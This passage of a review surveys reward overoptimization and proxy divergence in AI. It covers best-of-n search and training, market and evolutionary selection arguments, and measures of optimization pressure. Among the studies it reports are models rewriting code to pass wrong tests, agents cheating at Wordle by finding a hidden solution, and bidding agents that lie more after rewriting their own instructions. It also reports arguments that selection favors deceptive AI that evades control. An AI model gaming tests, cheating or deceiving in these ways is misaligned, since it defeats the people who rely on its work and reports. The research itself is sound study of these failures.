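Mathematics problems allow a more direct test because the answers are known. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a fixed language model to write up to 512 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A fixed reward model then chose one solution to each problem. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 solutions. Only the number of solutions changed, so the extra search caused the drop.

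The researchers' explanation is that a reward model is fairly reliable on ordinary answers, but a large sample also contains strange ones that it overrates. Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means marking down an answer when its score is uncertain. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If this network predicts the features of a new answer badly, the answer is probably unusual, and it loses points:

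adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

This λ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ in soft best-of-n. In one example, a long answer about how much laundry three people do gave the wrong number, but the reward model ranked it first out of 1,000. After the adjustment, it ranked 996th.

| Accuracy (%): peak → with 512 solutions | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
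|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Even this crude rule beat searching hard on a score that had stopped tracking correctness. But penalizing unusual answers can count against excellent ones. The typical answers here came from a model that already solved many of the school-level problems, so pessimism would probably help less on tasks where the usual answer is bad.

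Evolutionary search can produce the same kind of divergence. Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with flawed rewards and used GEPA, an evolutionary search method, to optimize the prompts of a model with fixed weights. In one task, the model had to connect two words through common phrases and list possible flaws in its own answer. The grader took these criticisms into account, so an answer could score higher by admitting no flaws. In another, the reward favored agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The optimized prompts generally increased proxy reward and cheating while lowering true reward. Deleting the instructions that encouraged cheating reversed part of the damage.

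In those runs, the researchers had explicitly told the model writing the prompts to look for ways to cheat. Without that instruction, it seemed less likely to suggest any, probably because of its safety training. The experiment shows what prompt search can do when someone directs it to find loopholes, but provides little evidence of how often it would find them by accident. It also suggests that earlier training can make a search less likely to exploit loopholes.

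### Feedback loops

An agent can drift towards a bad result even without a scorer ranking its drafts. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking*, in which a deployed model responds to the effects of its earlier outputs and gets better at its stated goal while making something else worse. "In-context" means that the lessons are in the text the model is reading, so they can change its behavior without changing its weights. In one of their examples, an agent's posts become more toxic as it pursues engagement on social media. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists exploiting feedback loops as one form of reward hacking in AI agents.

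*LCO* (2026) formally defines in-context reward hacking as occurring when an agent's record is more helpful but less safe after several steps than after the first. The definition is easy to apply once someone can score both qualities, but meeting it doesn't show that pursuing helpfulness caused the loss of safety.

Chen and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a model wrote a correct program but two of the four tests used for feedback were wrong. When the program failed one of the wrong tests, the model changed it to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the 16 correct tests that the researchers had kept hidden. The researchers found this behavior in open-weight and proprietary models, which sometimes wrote the tests' wrong answers directly into the code. The researchers had planted the wrong tests, but the situation is realistic because automatically generated tests often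 contain mistakes.

An agent that remembers earlier attempts can learn to repeat a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested AI agents on ten consecutive games of Wordle, with the solution hidden where they could find it and a memory that carried over between games. Three of the five models cheated, often after several honest games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. One would expect this from a system that learns from its own record, even though no weight update had reinforced the cheating.

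Tricks can also pass between agents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines how this happens among coding agents. In its experiments, agents sometimes submitted code containing a trick that they either left out of their written reasoning or presented there as legitimate.

### Who supplied the objective?

Whether search is a separate source of the problem depends on where its objective came from. In the best-of-n experiments, the operator chose an explicit scorer. The language model did not need to be optimizing for that score, and a different scorer would have selected different answers from the same drafts. Training had produced the faulty reward model, but the model writing the answers could have been well behaved. In these cases search by itself widened the gap between the score and the quality of the answers.

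A model may instead compare plans using a goal it learned in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) analyzes trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside them. If the CoinRun agent from the previous section could plan ahead, it would reach the end of the level more efficiently but still ignore the coin. Planning would make the agent more effective at pursuing a mistaken goal that came from training.

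Nobody knows how much of this internal search current language models do. Millidge doubted in 2022 that a network could do much of it while producing a single word, because the calculation has a fixed length and can't easily branch. But a model can also use the text it has already written as working memory, and Millidge saw this as another way for search to develop. That possibility matters more now that models commonly write long reasoning before they answer.

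Feedback loops usually mix the two cases. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the wrong tests came from outside, but the model gave up a correct program to satisfy them. Training on examples with wrong tests made models more resistant, so the tendency depended at least partly on their weights. The Wordle results also suggest this, because two of the five models never cheated in an environment where the other three did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a more careful comparison by giving closely related models the same tasks to examine whether reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating.

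## Market selection: how firms and customers choose among AI systems

A support chatbot can become more common because more companies buy it, without anyone retraining it or searching over its replies. Some writers on AI risk regard this as natural selection and expect it to favor deceptive or power-seeking systems. But people do most of the choosing, and a market can reward both honest and dishonest products. Two experiments that seem to show competition corrupting AI systems did not involve selection among rival products.

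### The conditions for selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential success).

Chatbots differ in price, accuracy and tone, and some win far more customers than others, so variation and differential success are easy to find. Inheritance is less obvious, because chatbots don't have offspring. Hendrycks counts any influence of earlier systems on later ones as inheritance. A vendor may fine-tune last year's model, a rival may copy its methods, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses older architectures, data and training environments.

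These conditions are easy to meet, as one of Hendrycks's own examples shows. Internet Explorer lost users because it had become slow and insecure and couldn't display many pages properly. Chrome spread, and Microsoft later built Edge on the same underlying technology. All three conditions held, and users ended up with faster and safer browsers. So we can't infer from the conditions alone whether selection will widen or narrow the gap between proxy and target.

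### Developers, customers and investors

A developer chooses among finished candidate models before release. It can run any tests it likes, or reject every candidate and train another. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The rejected candidates never reach the public, so outsiders rarely know what the developer selected against.

Customers choosing among AI products can see prices, response times and ratings, but usually can't inspect how a vendor trained its model. The buyer is also often not the user. A company that buys a support chatbot may care mostly about the cost per conversation, while the people who talk to it want refunds.

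Investors choose among firms based on expected returns. They fund a firm rather than a particular model, so a firm whose current chatbot sells badly can still raise enough to build the next one, and a firm with an excellent chatbot can run out of cash.

These choices can conflict. A developer might reject a candidate model that flatters users, even though customers would have preferred it, or investors might fund a vendor that wins customers only by selling below cost. A claim that "the market" selected a trait is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who chose and what the options were.

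### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the scientist George Price, splits a change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from some members having more descendants than others, and the other comes from descendants differing from their parents:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait of interest, and w is a member's success, measured by its number of descendants. Δz is the change in the trait from a member to its descendants, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to be more successful. E(w Δz) is the average of Δz, weighted by the parents' success. Biologists call the first term *selection* and the second *transmission*.

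Suppose two support chatbots each have half the market. One flatters customers in 10% of its replies and the other in 30%, so the average is 20%. A year later the market is the same size, but the first chatbot's share has fallen to 40% and the second's has risen to 60%. Their values of w are 0.8 and 1.2. If neither vendor had changed its product, the average would now be 22%, and the selection term is this two-point rise. But suppose both vendors also retrained their chatbots during the year, and each new version flatters customers 5 percentage points more often than the old one. The transmission term is then 5 points, and the average reaches 27%. Customers' move to the more flattering product accounts for only two points of the seven-point rise.

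The two terms can also have opposite signs. If both vendors had reduced flattery by 5 points, the average would have dropped to 17% even though customers were still moving towards the more flattering chatbot.

Training therefore belongs to the transmission term here, along with copying from rivals and changes to a chatbot's instructions. The market may still influence training, since vendors who see customers moving to more flattering chatbots may train their own to flatter more. The equation separates shifts in market share from changes to products, regardless of the reasons for either.

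Market selection has a lasting effect on AI systems only if each new version inherits traits from the one before. If versions were unrelated, the next release would erase any effect of a shift in market share.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as formal support for applying Darwinian reasoning to AI, and it does show that the reasoning doesn't depend on genes. However, the equation is true by definition wherever each later member of a population can be matched with an earlier one, so it applies equally to a market that makes products safer. A positive covariance also doesn't show what customers wanted, because the more flattering chatbot may have won customers simply by being cheaper.

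### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that selection will favor AIs over humans because natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and may become a dominant force in AI development. A system is *selfish* in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, even without malice or intention. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets them mate sooner with the mother. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long because its carriers would leave fewer cubs.

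The second premise depends on competition. Companies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and faster than people, and they drop human checks after months without a problem. Companies also set different limits on their agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so Hendrycks expects the first to perform better and spread. Once AI systems develop their own successors, many generations could pass within minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon have little influence.

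Whether the lawbreaking agent has an advantage depends on who suffers the consequences. If a company has to pay the agent's fines, or if the victims are the company's customers, it has good reason to avoid the agent. If the harm falls on strangers and nobody traces it, the company may profit. Hendrycks accepts that economic and global coordination could prevent this kind of competition, though the coordination would have to be unprecedented.

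The argument from speed also needs an extra step. Rewriting a program a thousand times an hour is very fast transmission, but it becomes selection only if some versions then spread more than others. As long as companies decide which versions to keep, selection may take much longer than the rewriting.

### Domestication, breeders and ecosystems

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, which breeders can select for docility. Even ruthless competition among companies needn't favor selfish systems if buyers want obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave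 if superintelligent AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

On this account, domestication means that humans control reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes house cats as only partly domesticated by that standard, because most roam unsupervised. It also mentions dogs that people bred to be aggressive towards other animals. Breeders get the traits they select for, but those traits may not be good for anyone else.

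Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat the danger as much closer in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

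One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still decide which agents reproduce, because they set the benchmarks.

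In an ordinary chatbot market, many parties influence which systems succeed, much as many breeders shape a domesticated species, and the two sides disagree about how much that matters. Müller and colleagues argue that even if developers select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, and markets may favor early release over safety. Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved many people with different preferences, as with medieval crops and dogs, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop in the same direction. If some breeders want addictive products, Boudry argues, the harm comes from human motives such as profit, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes for maximum appeal.

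Human control over how AI systems reproduce is a good reply to the claim that blind evolution is already under way. But such control is not enough to prevent proxy divergence. Cigarettes are a clear case, since companies controlled every step of production and sales still rose while smokers' health suffered. Human control does make it less likely that systems will promote their own survival against everyone's wishes.

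Another disagreement concerns what breeders select for. Breeding cows for milk doesn't help them escape. Selection for intelligence is different because it makes AI systems better at deceiving people and evading control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the researchers' institutes. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The comparison is fairly weak because a chess program never has to deal with the people who run it, whereas an AI agent that handles email or writes software often does.

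Boudry condensed these objections into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. It argues that Müller and colleagues overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Reply to Boudry*, they answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders will have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They said this copying did not result from evolution but could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. They would rather regulate before the danger is obvious, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society.

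In a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits people would give up, and that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that developers respond to deceptive behavior by retraining models and selecting against it. If they do, deception affects what they build next, and the kinds they miss are more likely to survive. Müller and colleagues make the same point about control in general, using antibiotic resistance as an analogy.

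The participants agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues don't claim that an ecosystem of evolving AI already exists. Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

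### When competition produces optimization

Economists have long debated a similar claim, that competition makes firms behave as if they maximized profits, whatever their managers intend. Armen Alchian's 1950 article *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* compares firms to travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads. If only one road has gas stations, everyone still driving after a while will be on that road, although nobody planned it. But in Alchian's account, firms need only make some profit to survive. The survivors are the more successful of the firms that happened to exist and may be far from the best possible.

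Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that come close to maximizing profits will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources. He concluded that economists can assume firms maximize profits, even if managers decide by habit or guesswork.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter were more skeptical. In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, firms follow *routines*, settled ways of doing things that work roughly like genes. Firms tend to look for new routines when results disappoint, and they often consider only routines similar to their current ones. Competition can spread better routines, but only those that some firm has tried, and conditions may change before the best one becomes dominant.

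Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested Friedman's claim with mathematical models. In a 1992 paper on investors, they showed that a market can favor irrational investors over rational ones because selection depends on how fast wealth grows. In their 2002 paper *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, they showed that selection does favor profit-maximizing firms, as Friedman said, if firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, though the economy as a whole may still not become efficient. Selection may no longer favor these firms when outside investment can also fund growth.

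Much of the AI industry relies on outside investment, so a developer can lose money for years as long as investors expect it to succeed later. Its survival therefore depends partly on investors' beliefs. Those beliefs may be right, but they are another proxy, and investors can reward impressive demonstrations or rapid growth as easily as a sound product.

A vendor may release several new versions of an AI product before a customer's contract ends, so a renewal partly rewards versions that have already been replaced. Customers' choices therefore probably select less for particular models than for the practices a vendor keeps from one release to the next, such as how it trains models and which tests it runs before release.

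In the economists' account, competition comes closest to optimization when firms keep the same practices for a long time, good results lead to growth, and a wide range of practices is already in use. Buyers must also be able to observe a quality for the market to select for it. Price and response time are easy to measure, so a slow, expensive chatbot will probably lose customers. But a vendor may not lose customers over a false but convincing answer, because they never find out it was false. Markets therefore probably select more effectively for low prices and speed than for honesty. Even if competition made every vendor maximize profit perfectly, profit would still be a proxy for what customers and everyone else wanted.

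### Moloch's Bargain: training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The procedure was as follows:

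1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Another language model plays twenty people with different personalities, each of whom chooses one of the messages.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make the majority's choice more likely.

In a version called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

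The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior.

These figures are easy to misread. The gains are percentage points above an even split in the simulated audience's choices between the trained model and the original. The increases in bad behavior are relative changes, often from a low starting point. The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3-point sales gain came from a Llama model whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The election gain also came from a Llama model, but the increases in disinformation and populism came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points.

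The following results pair each gain with the behavior of the same model, using text feedback throughout:

| Task and model | Gain over an even split | Share of messages with unwanted content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
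| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; harmful encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Unwanted content usually increased, but it can't explain most of the competitive success. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's sales pitches misrepresented the product, too few to produce a 5.9-point gain. In one Qwen run, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while sales hardly changed. Deception seems to have accompanied a more persuasive style, at least in sales.

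The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

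El and Zou's experiment tests training on a market signal, although they describe their results as a product of market competition. The audience's choices changed the weights of a single model, which generated both messages in each training comparison, and no seller lost its customers or went out of business. In the Price equation, training of this kind belongs to the transmission term. The comparison with real people suggests which version buyers would prefer if both were on sale, but the experiment didn't let the two versions compete over time.

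### Evolving Deception: agents that rewrite their instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses even more explicitly evolutionary language. In its experiment, two AI agents bid for a contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the agents say. Another copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the profiles and counts the deceptive claims. The experiment covered 50 such scenarios and six commercial models.

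An agent reviewed a bidding session and then rewrote its instructions. Without explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5 won 48% of the time after the rewrite, up from 6%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. The Qwen model's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 52% to 68%.

Even before the agents "evolved," and without permission to deceive, every model told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. Rewriting the instructions increased deception somewhat and wins much more, so it is unclear how many of the extra wins came from lying. Gemini won every contract when guided towards honesty, but it also made more deceptive claims per session than agents without such guidance, so its success is little evidence of whether honest bidders can compete.

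Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy." In evolutionary theory, this means that once nearly everyone in a population uses a strategy, a rare alternative can't spread. Testing this claim would require a population in which successful agents multiply and others disappear. In their study, each agent revised its instructions once, its weights stayed fixed, and no agent replaced another. The process is closest to iterative refinement, a form of inference-time search, with feedback from competition.

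### An experiment with real selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which new agents replaced bankrupt ones. Each population had twenty agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they tried to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Each replacement agent received a randomly reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

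One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other ignored mistakes and charged one unit for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) an agent wrote. The agents did not know these rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan to exploit the market. A neutral condition replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

| Average of ten runs | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
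|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, agents came closer to breaking even while their answers got much worse. If the target is correct arithmetic, this is proxy divergence in the strong sense. Prompts that led the model to write out its working made it more accurate but also more expensive, so the agents that used them went bankrupt. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

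The neutral condition shows why the transmission term matters. Accuracy rose there without any selection, perhaps because rewording tended to make prompts more elaborate, although the change was not statistically significant with only ten runs. If that tendency is real, selection in the token market also had to overcome it. In the other market, rewording may have caused some of the improvement, but final accuracy was still significantly higher than under random replacement.

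The two markets removed and copied agents in the same way but charged them for different things, and the one that fined mistakes produced answers closer to what a customer would want. Most real customers would stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, but only if they checked it. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose a task in which they already knew that longer working improves accuracy, but a company that switches to a cheaper support chatbot may not know in advance which other qualities will decline with the price.

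## Whether the strength of different processes can be compared

The Meta training run took around 10,000 steps, the search over mathematics problems went up to 512 solutions, and the simulated market replaced bankrupt agents for 25 rounds. Each process optimized a proxy, but steps, solutions and rounds are different units, so comparing how much optimization pressure each process applied requires a common scale. Writers have tried bits of optimization, KL divergence, the proxy score, and compute, but none of these works well for all three processes. Even for training and best-of-n, where most of the evidence comes from, different scales give different answers.

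### Bits of optimization

The oldest proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, then count how many are at least as good as the one that actually happened:

optimization in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

Getting the second-best of eight outcomes amounts to log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization, and getting a one-in-a-million result amounts to 19.9 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the calculation uses probabilities instead of counts, and it measures how surprising a result at least that good would be if nothing had been optimizing for it.

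This definition ignores how the result came about, so in principle it applies to any process. In practice it needs a ranking and a baseline. The proxy can supply the ranking, but the baseline is harder to choose. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post on LessWrong, quotes the one-in-a-million example and asks "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?"

For best-of-n, the model's ordinary replies are a natural baseline, so picking the best of 1,000 drafts amounts to about 10 bits of optimization. For training, the baseline could be the model before this round of training, or a network with random weights that can't write a sentence. Measuring from the random network gives far more bits for the same chatbot. For a market, the baseline could be a random pick from the products on sale, or from all the chatbots anyone could build, which nobody can list.

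*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews Yudkowsky's measure and some alternatives that also consider how much better one outcome is than another. It finds problems with each. Under one measure, adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the measured optimization arbitrarily small. A commenter on the post makes a simpler objection, that pressing a button that produces the best possible world would count as vastly more optimization than pressing one that produces a taco, even though both are equally easy to press.

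A comment on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes *power*, which shows up in the results, from *effort*, which is how much work a particular method has to do. The commenter notes that people often call effort "pressure." Bits measure power, but the warning that optimizing harder for a proxy will eventually backfire is about effort.

It is also unclear how to count work done once against work that is repeated. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, while the program had to search again in every game. The same problem arises for a support chatbot that is trained once but uses best-of-n for every reply. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and presents the measure as an ideal to approximate.

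### KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence is easier to calculate because it compares two sets of probabilities and needs no ranking of outcomes:

KL = sum over all replies of [new probability × log (new probability / starting probability)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose each of a chatbot's drafts either looks up the order or apologizes, and the share that look it up rises from 10% to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76 nats.

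For a trained language model, researchers can estimate the divergence by sampling its replies and comparing the probabilities that the old and new models give them. For best-of-n, many papers have used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 drafts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely replies, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is close to correct when every reply is very unlikely, as with long texts and a moderate number of drafts.

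Market shares are also proportions, so KL divergence can measure customers moving between existing products. When the shares of two support chatbots go from 50% each to 40% and 60%, the divergence is only 0.02 nats. But KL divergence can't measure the arrival of a new product, because the product's starting share is zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

### Proxy score and compute

The proxy score is an obvious candidate for measuring strength because it is what the process optimizes. Researchers can record it for both training and search if the two use the same reward model. Comparisons between scores from different reward models are much less meaningful. In experiments on creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) rated trained models through pairwise contests, as chess players are rated, and each judge's ratings formed a separate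 scale. In a market, customers also weigh price, speed and reputation, so there may be no single score to record.

Compute, or the number of steps, measures effort most directly. Developers know how many updates a training run made and how many drafts a search produced. But a long search may just be inefficient, and the same number of steps can have very different results. Raychev and colleagues trained one model with feedback from a judge they had tuned for the task. The model's quality rating from a separate, larger judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A model trained with an untuned judge of the same size as the tuned one was rated 542 at that step.

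| | Training | Best-of-n | Market selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | Depends on the baseline, such as the starting model | About log₂ n, compared with ordinary replies | At most log₂ of the number of products, compared with a random pick |
| KL divergence | Estimated from the two models' probabilities | At most log n − (n − 1)/n | From market shares, if no new product enters |
| Proxy score | Yes | Yes | Only if buyers use one score |
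| Compute or steps | Updates or computing time | Drafts or computing time | Rounds or years, with no clear conversion |

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

The founding experiment on this question put training and search on the same axis. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed to measure the true quality of a huge number of replies. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons between replies, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller *proxy* models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's replies against a proxy, by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

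In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α mostly sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the later decline pulls it down. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test. The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted what happened with up to 60,000. However, β multiplies d in one formula and log d in the other, so the two values can't be compared directly.

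Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the replies, and also to make them worse. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so ten times as many steps produced about a hundred times as much. In best-of-n, ten times as many drafts adds only about 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL "should not be used to compare" how much optimization different methods do. A model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, and a tiny but well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior.

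Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made the methods look more alike, though still not the same. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

Another result from Gao and colleagues counts against using the proxy score as a common scale. When they added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the model reached a higher proxy score at any given KL, but not a higher gold score. Two training runs with the same basic method and reward model can therefore have the same gold score but different proxy scores. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

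Later work suggests that the shape of a curve is a poor way to tell which process produced it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as KL increased. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

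In theory, best-of-n and training with a KL penalty should give similar results. The training problem has a known optimal solution, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n approaches it under certain limiting conditions. Khalaf and colleagues showed that a variant with a random number of drafts comes very close to it numerically. But these results describe the ideal endpoint of training, whereas Gao and colleagues measured models produced by gradient descent. Real training can make changes that increase KL without increasing the reward.

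We also can't simply add the strength of training to the strength of search. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a known problem in which reinforcement learning makes best-of-n perform worse when the number of drafts is large. This may well be because the trained model's drafts are more alike, so there is less to choose from.

### One law for the KL budget

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, go back to KL as the measure of pressure. They ask how far a model should move from its starting point, given the amount of preference data behind the reward model. Their answer is that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

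√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the *KL budget*, the most that the model may diverge from its starting point.

The theory treats the true quality of each possible reply as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A model with no information about quality gets the average. Aouad and colleagues prove that moving K nats away from such a model can gain at most σ√(2K), so 2 nats can gain at most 2σ and 8 nats at most 4σ. The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons give information about at most 2M replies. Once K is larger than about log M, increasing it further can add little. More data also help slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

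This upper limit covers any way of choosing replies, including reinforcement learning, but a model can use up its KL budget without getting the improvement the limit allows. The law levels off, while Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. In the part of the proof that shows the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true quality given the data, so on average it doesn't overrate the replies it selects. Under that assumption, optimizing harder never makes the result worse, so the theorem can explain why gains run out but not the strong form of proxy divergence.

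In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled the comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. One fixed language model wrote the test data, which had 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts. Aouad and colleagues applied both best-of-n and *exponential tilting* to these replies. Tilting weights every reply by its proxy score, using the same formula as soft best-of-n. They describe it as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

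The predicted dependence on M explained 97–99% of the variation in the results when the labels contained no noise. It fitted slightly less well with noisy labels, where a plain log M was marginally better for the smallest proxy. These fits used the highest gold score found at each M, so they test the data part of the law much more directly than the KL part.

None of the tests updated the weights of the model writing the replies, whether by reinforcement learning or any other method. Tilting only reweights replies that already exist, so it can't produce a new one or drift in directions that don't affect the reward. The paper says that its law is robust across optimization procedures, but both procedures select from the same fixed pool, and it lists policy training as future work. The experiments therefore don't address Gao and colleagues' objection to KL.

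### Three replies and eight vendors

A small example by the economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, is simple enough to calculate exactly. Gans uses it to show how training on a slightly wrong reward can lower quality, and the same numbers work for search and markets. In terms of the support chatbot, suppose it can write only three replies:

| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
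|---|---|---|---|
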